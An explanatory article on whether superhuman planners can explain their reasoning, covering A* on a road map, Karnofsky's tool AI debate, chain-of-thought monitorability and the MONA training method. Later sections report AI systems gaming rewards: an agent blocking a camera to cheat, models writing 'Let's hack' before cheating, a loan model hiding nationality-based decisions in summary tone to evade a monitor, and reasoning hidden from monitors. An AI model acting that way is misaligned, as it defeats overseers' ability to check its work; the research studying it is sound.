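# Whether capable planning systems can explain their reasoning in terms people understand

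## What it means for a planner to explain its reasoning

In artificial intelligence, a planner is a program that looks for a sequence of actions leading from a present situation to a desired one. Planners find routes for drivers, move robots around warehouses and schedule deliveries. As the stakes have risen, users have begun to want reasons along with the plans, and a research field called explainable planning tries to supply them. This is hardest when the planner is better at planning than anyone who might question it. People usually judge a colleague's reasons by comparing them with what they would have done themselves, but that comparison is of little use with a system that plans better than any human. It is disputed whether such a system could still explain why its plans are good in terms people can follow.

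*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (Sarwar, 2025) lists the inputs a planner usually needs: a model of the environment, the initial situation, the available actions and the condition that counts as success. A very small road map has all of these.

### A route on a five-junction map

A driver wants to get from junction A to junction E. Five one-way roads are open: A to B takes 4 minutes, A to C takes 3, B to D takes 6, C to D takes 5 and D to E takes 4. A sixth road, a bridge from B straight to E, would take 5 minutes, but it is closed today.

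The *state* is the junction where the car stands. An *action* is driving along one road, and the *goal* is to be at E. The *world model* is the list of roads, times and closures, which the planner can use to work out where each action would lead without moving the car.

On a map this small a planner could simply try every route. Real road networks can have hundreds of millions of segments, so a planner needs a rule for deciding which half-finished routes deserve attention. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael (1968), in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths*, supplied one with the algorithm A* (pronounced "A-star"). It gives every junction *n* that it reaches a score

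f(n) = g(n) + h(n),

where g(n) is the cost of the cheapest route found so far from the start to *n*, and h(n) is an estimate of the cost still to come. This score is the planner's *evaluation function*, the rule by which it rates plans it has not yet followed to the end. For h the three authors suggested the airline distance to the goal, since no road can be shorter than that. Suppose that on this map the straight-line estimates, turned into minutes at top speed, are 8 from A, 4 from B, 7 from C, 3 from D and 0 from E.

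A* keeps a list of open junctions, ones it has reached but not yet explored. It takes the junction with the lowest score, follows every road out of it, scores the junctions at the far ends, and repeats. It stops when the lowest-scoring open junction is the goal.

| Step | Junction taken | New scores (so far + to go) | Open list afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B: 4 + 4 = 8; C: 3 + 7 = 10 | B 8, C 10 |
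| 2 | B | D: 10 + 3 = 13 | C 10, D 13 |
| 3 | C | D: 8 + 3 = 11, replacing 13 | D 11 |
| 4 | D | E: 12 + 0 = 12 | E 12 |
| 5 | E | goal, stop | |

The search first heads towards B, because B is close to E in a straight line and the estimate doesn't account for the closure. It then finds a faster way to D through C and ends with the route A–C–D–E, which takes 12 minutes.

Hart, Nilsson and Raphael proved that A* always finds a shortest route if h never overestimates the remaining distance. Suppose A* stopped at the goal with a longer route. Some junction on the shortest route would still be on the open list, and because h doesn't overestimate, that junction's score would be no higher than the length of the shortest route. That score would be lower than the goal's, so A* would have taken the junction first.

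### Three answers to "why this route?"

The driver asks why the planner chose A–C–D–E. One possible answer is the table above, the complete record of the search. A patient person can read that record for a map of five junctions, but nobody could read one for a map of a continent. Sarwar separates explanations of the algorithm, which mostly help the people who build and debug planners, from explanations of the model, which concern the merits of the plan however the planner found it. Drivers mostly want explanations of the model.

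A driver who asks "why?" often means "why not go through B?" The textbook *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) describes such contrastive questions as having the form "Why P and not Q?", where P is the proposed plan and Q, the foil, is the alternative the listener expected. Here the answer is that the route through B takes 14 minutes and the recommended one takes 12. Sarwar's system produces such answers by turning the user's question into a constraint ("the route must pass through B"), planning again under that constraint, and comparing the two plans.

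The third answer, "the bridge is closed," is the one a passenger would give, but it takes some work to define what makes it right. *Why is My Route Different Today?* (Schild, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2025) offers a definition for traffic. Each road has two travel times, one for free-flowing traffic and one for current conditions. An explanation of a route is a set of delays and closures that would still make the route the fastest if every other road returned to its free-flow time. The best explanation is the smallest such set.

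Suppose that, besides the bridge closure, roadworks have slowed the road from A to B from its normal 3 minutes to 4. If the roadworks were removed and the bridge stayed closed, A–C–D–E would still be the fastest route, at 12 minutes against 13 for the next best. If the bridge reopened and the roadworks stayed, A–B–E would be fastest, at 9 minutes. So the bridge closure explains the planner's route and the roadworks do not, although both are on the driver's usual route.

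Finding the smallest set is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly on every large map. Schild and colleagues therefore let a delay count partially, which turns the search into a linear program, a kind of problem computers solve efficiently. In an example from Seattle, their definition identifies heavy traffic on the Route 520 bridge as the reason for sending a driver along the I-90 instead. The explanation is short because one obstruction accounts for most of the route choice and "bridge" is already a common word, but neither condition is guaranteed for other planners.

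### Plausible, faithful and checkable

An explanation can be good in several largely unrelated ways. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish *plausible* explanations, which people find convincing, from *faithful* ones, which accurately represent the process that produced the result. A planner's explanation is faithful if it names the considerations that actually led to the plan. For planning, it matters as much that an explanation is *checkable*, meaning that the listener can use it to establish that the plan is good without trusting the planner.

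The explanation "This route avoids the school traffic" is unfaithful because the world model contains nothing about schools. It is still plausible, and a driver would probably accept it on a weekday morning, but it gives the driver no way to test whether the route is the fastest.

The explanation "E had the lowest score on the list, so the search stopped" is faithful because it describes step 5. But it proves nothing to a listener who does not know that the estimates are never too high, and few drivers would find it satisfying.

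Anyone can check the comparison of 12 minutes with 14 here by adding up the times of the only two open routes from A to E. But the comparison is, strictly speaking, unfaithful, because A* never computed the 14. It dropped the route through B at step 3, when it found that it could reach D in 8 minutes through C instead of 10 through B. A justification can therefore be true and useful without describing anything that happened in the search that found the plan.

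Adding up every route is impractical on a larger map, but the teaching text *Verifying a Solution* describes a neater check. The checker writes beside each junction its shortest time from the start: 0 at A, 4 at B, 3 at C, 8 at D and 12 at E. For every open road, the checker adds the road's length to the number at its beginning and subtracts the number at its end. The recommended route passes if no result is negative and every road on the route gives exactly zero. Here the road from B to D gives 4 + 6 − 8 = 2 and the other four give 0, so the route passes. The test works because, when the results are added along any route from A to E, the intermediate numbers cancel, leaving the route's length minus 12. If no road gives a negative result, then no route can take less than 12 minutes, regardless of who supplied the numbers or how.

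Computer scientists call such a list a certificate. Näher, Schweitzer and colleagues define a certifying algorithm as one that produces an easily verified proof with every output, so the user doesn't have to trust the program. In *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning*, Dold, Helmert and colleagues (2025) modified A* to write out a proof that no plan has a lower cost, which a separate program can verify. The proof overestimates the set of states the planner could reach at each cost, and shows that even this set contains no goal state at a lower cost than the plan's. Someone who sees the verifier's result learns that the plan is optimal, but very little about why.

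A certificate also depends on the accuracy of the world model behind it. If the bridge were open, its entry would be 4 + 5 − 12 = −3 and the proof would fail. Checking the arithmetic won't establish whether the bridge is open, so someone has to inspect the bridge itself.

How much an explanation lets a listener check also depends on the claim. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the example of a maze. A line drawn through the maze proves that a way out exists, but not that it leads to the nearest of three exits. Fok and Weld conjecture that a person would need to see the shortest path to each exit to verify that.

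Fok and Weld argue that for a single decision, checkability matters more than faithfulness, since a person who can verify the answer doesn't need to know how the machine reached it. Jacovi and Goldberg worry more about people who can't verify the answer, such as a judge who is shown a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a convincing but unfaithful explanation, and has only that explanation to go on. The two positions are compatible, because unfaithful reasons do limited harm when people can check a plan, and faithfulness matters much more when they can't. But people are badly placed to judge faithfulness. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation, so human ratings measure plausibility. Researchers use indirect tests instead, and the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026)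 reports that their results can vary with the task and the model.

### Fixed programs and language models

The proof about A* applies only while the program stays as it was when it was studied. *Self-modification*, a system's rewriting of its own program or parameters, can invalidate such a proof without anyone noticing. For example, the route planner might revise its estimates from experience and, after some slow mornings, raise the one at C from 7 minutes to 12, although the true remaining time is 9. Junction C now scores 15, so A* goes through B to D (13), on to E (14), and stops with a 14-minute route without exploring C, which would have led to a 12-minute one. The search procedure is unchanged, but it no longer guarantees the fastest route.

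Ruling out self-modification therefore seems a good first step towards a planner people can understand, because what the designers knew about the program at the start stays true. How far this helps is less clear. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, discussed planners that do not modify themselves and only report plans to people, which he called planning oracles. In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, Yudkowsky (2012) wrote that giving up self-modification "eliminates only one dimension of the work", and he thought it unlikely, though not impossible, that people could build a smarter-than-human oracle without self-modification. Keeping a program fixed also only preserves what its designers already understood about it, and the designers of some systems understood little to begin with.

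Language models are the prominent case. A language model is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose settings, called parameters, come from training rather than from a programmer. Given some text, it computes a probability for each possible next word or word fragment. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. A *reasoning trace*, or chain of thought, is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. It can serve as working memory, because each later step takes the earlier words as input. Developers often train this behaviour by *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts many problems, a program or a person scores the attempts, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. If the score depends only on the final answer, it does not directly reward traces that people can read. *Latent reasoning* is computation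 that a model does in its internal numbers without writing it out. Every model does some of it between words, and some designs pass the internal numbers directly to the next step instead of reducing them to a word.

A reasoning trace looks like the search table for the road map but is less reliable as an explanation. The table lists the quantities that decided the route, whereas a trace is text that a much larger calculation produced and may or may not have relied on. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) describes the explanations language models give of themselves as plausible by default, and suggests that training on human feedback could work against faithfulness.

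### Three routes to an explanation

The debate covers three ways of turning a planner's calculation into something a person can use, all of which came up in the discussion below Yudkowsky's essay. One is to build the planner so that people can read its reasoning as it happens. The road-map search happens to be readable in this way because it works with junctions and minutes. Yudkowsky thought a superhuman planner with thoughts humans could interpret was conceivable but hard to build.

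Another approach is to leave the planner's reasoning unconstrained and run the finished result through a fixed translator. Holden Karnofsky, whose 2012 proposal for a planner that reports its calculation had prompted the essay, wanted a set procedure for "printing" plans that would pursue no aim of its own. For the road map, the procedure might fill in the same template for every driver, giving the route, its time, the runner-up's time, and the closures that made the difference.

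The remaining approach is an explainer that predicts what its particular listener will understand. A driver who hasn't heard about the bridge needs to be told about it, while one who already knows and was planning to go from B to D needs to be told about the 14 minutes. Model reconciliation is one version of this approach, and corrects the listener's picture of the world just enough for the plan to make sense. Yudkowsky suspected that explaining anything complicated would require predicting what the listener will understand, since even ordinary talk may depend on predicting how the hearer will take one's words. He also thought this was dangerous, because a program that selects statements by their predicted effect on a listener is itself searching for a plan, one that includes changing the listener's beliefs.

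## The view that a planner can compute first and explain afterwards

The fullest defence of leaving a planner's reasoning alone and translating its results came from Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) declined to recommend the Singularity Institute, the charity where Yudkowsky worked on the dangers of advanced AI, partly because it seemed to assume that any very powerful AI would act in the world in pursuit of a goal. Karnofsky thought a program that only calculates and reports was both more likely and safer. He called such a program a tool AI, and Yudkowsky, in his reply, called it a planning oracle.

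### The Google Maps comparison

Google Maps plans routes far better than its users do, and few people find its advice mysterious. As Karnofsky described it, the software considers several routes, scores each on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one on a map. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings and get another. Giving the user a false belief would not raise any score in the program.

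Karnofsky generalised this with two short sets of instructions, one for a tool and one for an agent. Both first calculate which action would maximise some quantity P, given a fixed body of data. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool summarises the calculation for the user, including the recommended action, its likely intermediate outcomes, and other actions that would score well. Since the tool is not instructed to bring about a high value of P, Karnofsky saw no reason to expect a deceptive summary, though a tool could still misread a question and rank the wrong option first.

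If programmers can separate a program's calculations from its actions, they can turn an agent into a tool by having it report its results instead of acting on them. Karnofsky held that this separation is possible in almost all modern software. IBM's Watson, which competed on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could just as well have displayed its candidate answers with their scores. Karnofsky also suspected, without much confidence, that intelligence itself involves considering and scoring possible actions before performing any of them. If so, a programmer could always stop the machine after it scores the actions and before it performs one.

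In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, Yudkowsky disputed that Google Maps is typical of software. Computers reallocate memory without a user's approval, cars apply stability control unprompted, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. People notice the software they interact with and overlook the rest. These examples count against the idea that software naturally ends up as an adviser, but they don't refute the separability claim. Someone could make a stability-control program display its decisions and wait for approval, although the delay would make it useless on an icy bend.

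However, separating planning from the later steps helps more with safety than with explanation. Programmers can keep a program from executing its plans by leaving out the instruction to do so, but to get a summary they have to write an instruction to summarise, and they may not know how.

### The program, line by line

Karnofsky had written the idea out as code a year earlier, in emails to Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported the institute. *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), which made the exchange public, contains a first version of only two lines. One predicts the result of a hypothetical action and the other prints the prediction. In that version a person supplies the plan, so only its consequences need explaining. The later version also finds the plan. Here are its lines, with what each would do on the five-junction road map.

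| Line | What it does | On the road map |
|---|---|---|
| `utility_function = construct_utility_function(process_user_input());` | Turns the user's request into a rule for scoring outcomes | "Get me to E quickly" becomes "fewer minutes score higher" |
| `foreach $action in $all_possible_actions` | Takes each possible action in turn | Takes the two open routes, A–C–D–E and A–B–D–E |
| `$action_outcome = prediction_function($action,$data);` | Predicts what the action would lead to | Adds up the road times: 12 and 14 minutes |
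| `$utility = utility_function($action_outcome);` | Scores the predicted outcome | Gives −12 and −14 |
| `if ($utility > $leading_utility)` … | Keeps the action if it beats the best so far | Keeps A–C–D–E |
| `report($leading_action);` | Presents the winner to the user | Shows the route and what to expect along it |

Karnofsky thought the first function needed only a human-level understanding of what the speaker wants. The data and the list of actions are fixed, so the program doesn't gather more. The last function, `report`, calls an interface like Google Maps that breaks the action into parts and shows predictions for different times and conditions. Only `prediction_function` has to do something that people and computers couldn't do in 2011. He imagined that researchers would work out how humans predict things and then run the same method on better hardware.

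Tallinn identified `prediction_function` as the dangerous line. He and Karnofsky had agreed to assume that the system could outdo the best human teams at every intellectual task, so Tallinn argued that the function was effectively "a rug" hiding all the difficulties. For example, a system working on a very hard question might take over extra computing resources to answer it. Karnofsky replied that prediction is a calculation like any other, and that people can predict the results of actions without performing them.

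The loop in the middle makes explanation look easier than it is. The program scores every action, so when a user asks "why not go through B?", it has already computed the answer. But nobody can list every possible action in a realistic problem, and as Yudkowsky pointed out, even Google Maps doesn't try every route. A planner that searches selectively, like A*, has to compute the comparison separately to explain its choice.

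The view also relies heavily on the assumption that the prediction function copies the human one. If it did, its intermediate steps might concern things people already have words for, and `report` could display them. If researchers obtained the function in some other way, someone would first have to work out what its internal quantities represented. Stuart Armstrong, replying to Karnofsky in *Tools versus agents*, thought the ability to summarise was nearly the whole problem.

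### A printer without a goal

Karnofsky offered a more precise version in the comments below Yudkowsky's reply. He used AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent that learns about an unknown environment and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI would need unlimited computing power, so Karnofsky supposed that someone had found an efficient approximation.

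The program would compute an optimal policy, meaning a rule for what to do in each situation, and "print" it in readable form. It would also answer questions about the policy's effects, using AIXI's probabilities. The printer and the question-answerer would both be fixed algorithms with no goals of their own, and nothing in the program could carry out the policy.

People would then study the output. If the policy looked destructive, they would adjust the program, perhaps by changing the quantity it maximised, and run it again. Once the policy looked safe and desirable, they would implement it by other means. Karnofsky allowed that "more automation may be called for" after enough successful rounds.

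This is a strong design for faithful explanation because a fixed printer can't adjust its answers to persuade the listener, and those answers draw on the same predictions that selected the policy. It is less certain that the listener could understand them. Yudkowsky objected that AIXI might represent the world in any way at all, including ways no simple printer could turn into human terms. Karnofsky answered that this difficulty had come up many times with ordinary software. A dump of Google Maps' calculations would have meant nothing to him, but the route map still shows what the program predicts and roughly why.

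Another commenter pointed out that Google Maps can display its answers on a map because its designers knew in advance that every answer would be a route, and they chose to show it as a line. A planner for arbitrary problems might return a medical treatment one day and a factory design the next, and its designers could not prepare a display for every kind of answer. The planner would need a general method of deciding what was useful to show, and the commenter thought that defining "useful" would bring back the problems Karnofsky wanted to avoid.

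The success of Google Maps is thus good evidence that fixed printers work when a planner's outputs are all of one kind, but weak evidence about whether they would work for a general planner. Existing explanation tools for automated planners cover more than routes, but they usually start from a world model that people wrote.

### Planners that do not rewrite themselves

Many of the institute's supporters told Karnofsky that very powerful AI would almost certainly come from a program rewriting its own source code, and that the result would inevitably be an agent. Karnofsky doubted both claims. He thought self-improving programs sounded powerful but had so far led to few explosive gains. He added that developers could let a program improve itself for a set number of rounds, or to a set level of ability, and then use the result as a tool. A program able to improve itself in the relevant way would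 also probably already be intelligent enough to be extremely useful as a tool.

The emails to Tallinn explain that last answer. A chess program can teach itself by trial and error because its designers can simulate chess perfectly. Nobody can simulate the whole world, so a program that improved its own general intelligence would need a formal account of what counts as an improvement. People who had such an account could build the intelligent program directly. Tallinn still expected developers to use early versions of an AI to help write later ones, much as programmers use compilers to compile themselves. Karnofsky agreed, but expected them to do it in clearly safe ways, such as asking the AI for suggestions and reviewing them.

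Stopping after a set number of rounds answers the claim that self-improvement must produce an agent, but it makes explanation harder. Although the final program would be fixed, no person would have written it, and a printer designed for the original program might not work on it.

*Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent*, a page on the AI safety reference site Arbital, describes a related scenario in which developers build the first decisively powerful AI from algorithms that people understand. The AI gets its advantage from something like a very large computing cluster. It does not modify itself extensively, and people continuously monitor its processes and the problems it is trying to solve. Unlike Karnofsky's tool, it may also act.

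The scenario rests on weaker assumptions than Karnofsky's forecast. Karnofsky thought software development normally produces reporting programs, and he expected self-improvement to arrive too late to matter. According to Arbital, nobody knows whether a system without self-modification could come first. That depends on how much ability developers would give up by forbidding self-modification, and on whether they could coordinate to forbid it. Even if they did, a program that can't alter itself might build something outside itself that thinks in a different way, much as humans can't rewire their brains but changed how they do arithmetic by inventing calculators.

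A critic in the discussion below the page saw no meaningful difference between self-modification and the existing use of AI systems to help design AI. A defender replied that the important question was whether people still understood the result. The defender wrote that one could describe a neural network as improving itself during training, but that with the systems of the time, people could still understand the algorithm.

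That reply depends on what "known algorithm" means. Developers know exactly how training adjusts a network's parameters, because they wrote the procedure. But knowing the procedure isn't enough to know what planning method the trained network uses, and a faithful explanation would have to describe that method.

### Whether tools would lose to agents

The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that competition would push people from tools to agents even if tools worked, partly because human involvement slows the process. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, if people account for a fraction p of the time, even an infinitely fast machine can speed up the whole process by a factor of at most 1/p. A trading firm whose staff cause half the delay can at most double its speed while they remain involved.

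The temptation to do without explanations grows as planners improve, because reading them takes up a larger share of the total time. Suppose a planner needs nine minutes to find a plan and a person needs one minute to read the reasons for it. Skipping the reasons would save a tenth of the time. If a better planner needs only six seconds, reading takes up about nine tenths of the time, and skipping it would make the process eleven times as fast.

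Human review can also stop being useful. In advanced chess, where people play with the help of computers, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves. Later players did well by choosing among moves the programs suggested. According to Branwen, from about 2007 human mistakes, sometimes just slips of the mouse, increasingly decided games, and people now contribute mainly by preparing openings.

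Branwen also argued that acting makes a system more intelligent. A system that can choose its next example or experiment can learn more from each one than a system with a fixed data set. AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, first learned to predict the moves in human games, then went from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself. Branwen also gave a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always choose to only report. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn in which cases acting doesn't help. It also covers only performance, so an agent that matches a tool's plans may still be much harder to understand.

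Karnofsky had already responded to an early form of the economic argument, that groups racing for power would build agents. He replied that these groups would have to ignore conventional wisdom about safety, and that people so reckless wouldn't use the institute's safety theories either. That is a reasonable point against funding the institute, but it does little to support the forecast that tools would be the norm. Branwen's essay lists Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) as the opposing view, which holds that narrow tools win economically despite the advantages of agency.

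A different reply draws on language models. They get most of their ability from learning to predict a fixed body of text, and a smaller amount of further training and software lets them act as agents. On this view, tools and agents don't compete, because the tool is the agent's main component. But that gives no reason to expect people to leave the tool as it is instead of building an agent from it.

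### The forecast in 2026

Karnofsky wrote in 2012 that a tool "ought to be our default picture" of how general AI would work. Tallinn had already estimated the probability of a fuller version of this view, in which the first general AI would be such a tool, would have no side effects, and would not be used to create another kind of AI. He thought Karnofsky gave this scenario a probability of over 99 per cent, a figure Karnofsky called not exactly right but perhaps close enough. Tallinn's own estimate was below 10 per cent, and probably below 1 per cent, because the scenario combined so many conditions.

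For a while Karnofsky seemed to be right, as the chatbots that spread from late 2022 answered questions and left the acting to people. But by 2023 developers were connecting the same models to web browsers and command lines, and this is now routine. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, the online companion to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, says that AI companies try to build agents because users want them. The site takes a side in the dispute, but the companies' products support it on this point, since they include models that write and run software, operate computers and carry out long tasks with little supervision.

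Later events also counted against the tool approach on two narrower questions. Karnofsky had told Tallinn that hooking Google Maps up to a car was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person", but driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities. A commenter on Yudkowsky's reply had proposed a test: whether, within a decade, military drones would carry out on their own the tasks that then needed a pilot. Branwen reports that American officials had firmly denied any such plan, but that by 2019 Pentagon papers were discussing autonomous weapons that people could audit only afterwards.

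Karnofsky did better on self-modification. Deployed language models mostly run with fixed parameters, and developers change them by training and releasing a new version. AI reached its present abilities without any running program having to rewrite its own code. Models do now write much of the code used to develop their successors, as Tallinn expected. Arbital's commenters disagreed about whether writing a successor's code counts as self-modification.

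Keeping a program fixed does not make it understandable, though, and Karnofsky became less hopeful fairly early that such programs could be understood. *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016) announces the change, and a longer Open Philanthropy document, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, gives the reasons. Deep learning (the training of large neural networks) and reinforcement learning seemed to make it extremely hard to achieve the transparency that Karnofsky had thought generally possible. With reinforcement learning, it also seemed that effective agents might be much easier to build than effective tools. Karnofsky had been aware of both possibilities in 2012 but thought them unlikely. Karnofsky now thought that tools still had some potential but were more likely to prove infeasible.

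Present models support Karnofsky's original separability claim for executing plans but not for scoring them. A language model outputs text, and separate software controls whether any command in that text runs, so a developer can make an agent show each command and wait for approval. But a language model keeps no list of plans with a value beside each, so `report` has no such list to print. If the model compares whole plans, it does so in the text it writes or in internal numbers that nobody has labelled. When users ask such a system to explain its plan, the explanation usually comes from the same network that produced the plan, often after training that rewarded answers people rated highly, rather than from a fixed printer like the one Karnofsky described.

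## The view that the reasoning itself should be done in readable steps

A fixed printer like Karnofsky's would have little to print from a large neural network, so several groups have proposed changing the planner itself to plan in words or in concepts people already have. Its steps would then serve as the explanation, as the search table did for the five-junction map, and nobody would need to translate a finished plan. The proposals differ in how they would achieve this, and each depends on an assumption that could be false.

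### Written thoughts as working steps

The institute where Yudkowsky worked, by then renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wanted to test the idea on language models. MIRI (2021) announced the Visible Thoughts Project and offered $1.2 million for a set of training examples. The examples would be text adventure games, in which a player types actions and a "dungeon master" describes what happens. Human authors would write down the thoughts behind each passage before writing the passage.

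In MIRI's sample, the player is a student at a magical academy who hears a shout and asks a friend, Lior, what it was. According to the written thoughts, the shout came from Morven, a fire mage who is about to attack a zombie, and Lior recognises the voice but doesn't know about the zombie. In the story text that follows, Lior hopes that Morven won't set the academy on fire. Someone who has read the thoughts can see why Lior says this and what Lior doesn't know.

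MIRI wanted about 100 stories of 1,000 steps each, with some 250 words of thoughts and 50 words of story per step. Writing these roughly 30 million words would take one author about 20 years. MIRI would then retrain a large language model to work in two modes, one writing the next thought from the story so far and the other writing the next passage from the story and that thought. Since the passage would depend on the thought, an operator could change the thought and check that the story changed to match.

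The project was a bet that the thoughts people can write down are enough to produce good work, and that a model trained on them would really use them. One objection is that the network would still produce each thought by an unknown process, so the thoughts might be as hard to explain as the story had been. MIRI accepted this and described the project as less ambitious than research that looks inside the network. Nate Soares, who wrote the announcement, had little hope for safety plans that rely on human-readable AI thoughts, but thought it worth finding out how far modern systems could work through readable intermediate steps. MIRI closed the project in May 2024. Harlan (2024) recalled the idea in *MIRI's May 2024 Newsletter* as "relatively promising" but a longshot.

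Meanwhile, researchers had found a much easier way to get written reasoning. When asked to work through a logic problem step by step, a language model often did so, and its answers improved. In August 2022, the AI safety researcher Tamera Lanham built on this finding to propose *externalised reasoning oversight*. People or programs would read a model's reasoning before anyone acted on its answer, and block any answer that rested on reasoning they disapproved of, such as a plan to deceive the user.

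This works only if the written reasoning produces the answer. Lanham wanted tests for that, which seemed possible because researchers can edit the text as well as read it. Lanham also wanted models that could hardly reason any other way. A network with fewer layers, for example, can compute less between words and so depends more on what it writes. *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning* uses the same idea as a defence against designs that rely on latent reasoning.

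One commenter doubted that anyone could guarantee honest reasoning, since people often rationalise their decisions even in private thought. Lanham hoped that good tests would expose reasoning that had no effect on the answer. Lanham later worked on such tests, and Anthropic's *Measuring and Improving the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* reports that models' written reasoning sometimes does not affect their answers, depending on the task and the size of the model.

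Another critic raised a problem that would remain even if the planner's trace were a completely accurate record of its reasoning. When people have driven species extinct, they have mostly done so by accident, while changing the environment for other reasons. A planner designing a fusion generator might likewise never consider the effects on people, so its trace would contain nothing alarming, and the overseer would have to foresee the harm unaided. Lanham replied that the proposal was meant to catch reasoning people would disapprove of, not every danger, and that other models could check plans for side effects. This is a fair defence of the proposal, but the objection applies to any readable planner. Even a faithful explanation covers only what the planner considered, so a person judging the plan would still need to find out what it overlooked.

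### Tasks too long to do without writing

If models sometimes ignore their written reasoning, supporters of this view need a reason to expect models to use it when making difficult plans. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) offers one based on the structure of the networks. Nearly all leading language models are Transformers, which process text through a fixed stack of layers. Within the network, results pass only from lower layers to higher ones. A result from a high layer can get back to the bottom only if the model writes it down as a word and then reads that word as input.

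The number of layers in a network limits how many dependent steps it can do without writing anything down. Suppose a network has 100 layers and each layer can do one step of a calculation. If a task takes 1,000 steps, each needing the result of the one before, the calculation has to pass through the text at least nine times. A planner that looks many moves ahead, with each move depending on the last, may well face such a task. Its trace would then serve as working memory, and people could see part of the computation.

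The argument shows that long tasks require some writing, but not that people can understand that writing. A model could use words with private meanings. Korbak and colleagues think this is unlikely by default, because models learn from an enormous amount of human text and tend to use words as people do. They are describing current models, though, and different training could change how models use words.

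Models also write out reasoning that they could do internally, which Korbak and colleagues call a propensity to think out loud. A model that could find the way from A to E internally might still list the roads one by one. Training could remove that habit without making the model worse at finding routes, but no amount of training would let the 100-layer network do 1,000 dependent steps without writing. Some models have written "Let's hack" before cheating on a test, and it is often unclear whether they needed to write it. In a talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak reported that models often fail to keep information out of their traces even when users tell them to. This suggests that the habit is strong in present models, but it doesn't show that they need to write out their reasoning.

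The most serious difficulty is that a model can need its trace and still omit the important part. It might write down harmless intermediate results and do the rest of the reasoning internally. As networks become able to do more internally, fewer tasks will require written reasoning, and latent reasoning could remove the need altogether. Korbak and colleagues concede all this and call the opportunity to monitor reasoning fragile, but they argue that an incomplete trace still lets monitors catch misbehaviour they would otherwise miss. They ask developers to measure how well people can monitor each model and to consider the results before releasing it.

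Readable reasoning steps are better suited to catching misbehaviour than to explaining plans. One suspicious line may be enough to stop a plan, but someone who wants to know why a plan is good needs most of the reasons for it, including any that the model never had to write down.

### Rewarding steps that people approve in advance

Developers now train many models by reinforcement learning on final results, which doesn't favour strategies people understand over ones they don't. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed changing what the training rewards. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, training pushes the system to choose, in each state *s*, the action *a* with the highest value of

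r(s, a) + the expected sum of all later rewards.

MONA replaces the later rewards with an overseer's judgement:

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a).

Here r_I is the immediate reward, and r_A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing the action's later results. If a strange move pays off ten steps later, ordinary training reinforces it whether or not anyone knows why it worked, while MONA reinforces it only if the overseer expected it to help.

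On the road map, ordinary training would reward the turn from A towards C because the whole trip took only 12 minutes. Under MONA, an overseer who knew that the bridge was closed would approve the turn, but one who thought the bridge was open would prefer B, and the planner would learn to go that way. Farquhar and colleagues would allow the planner to explain the turn before the overseer judges it, but they warn that this makes training more likely to reward an action that only looks good.

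Farquhar and colleagues tested their method, MONA, in Camera Dropbox, a simulated four-by-four grid where an agent is meant to push only one of two boxes into a hole. A camera ends the run when it detects a box going in. Each box earns a point, so the agent can score twice by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both into the hole. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates from the data that Farquhar and colleagues released and adds a run with a different overseer.

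| Training | Cheated | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with an ideal overseer | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with a learned overseer (best run) | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The ideal overseer had an unrealistic advantage, because the researchers computed its approval from a policy that already solved the task in the intended way. Heath's learned overseer was a program trained on examples of good and bad behaviour. The agent never cheated with that overseer, but it usually failed to do the task. Heath trained it for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so these results may owe as much to the short training as to the overseer.

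An experiment with loan applications shows why people who want readable planning should care about the reward as well as the text. A language model had to summarise each application without mentioning nationality, then accept or reject it from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70 per cent of the time. The model gained one point for each correct decision and lost one for each error, so if it ignored nationality it could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points per decision.

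With ordinary training, the model scored higher than that, although a monitor found almost no mention of nationality in the summaries. The model had learned to describe similar finances more gloomily for English applicants than for Welsh ones, and to base its decision on the tone. Although the summaries were in plain English, a person reading one would have had little chance of spotting the reason for the decision. With MONA, the model scored close to 0.4, and switching the nationality on an application made little difference.

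MONA has a drawback for planners meant to outperform people. In AlphaGo's second game against the champion Lee Sedol, its 37th move looked like a blunder to top players, who later recognised it as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues accept that a program trained with MONA would find such a move difficult or impossible to learn, and they don't recommend the method for current systems. But they point out that judging a step is easier than thinking of it, so a planner could still become far better than its overseer. They also prove that if the overseer's approval correctly reflects how well an expert would do after each action, the trained planner does at least as well as the expert.

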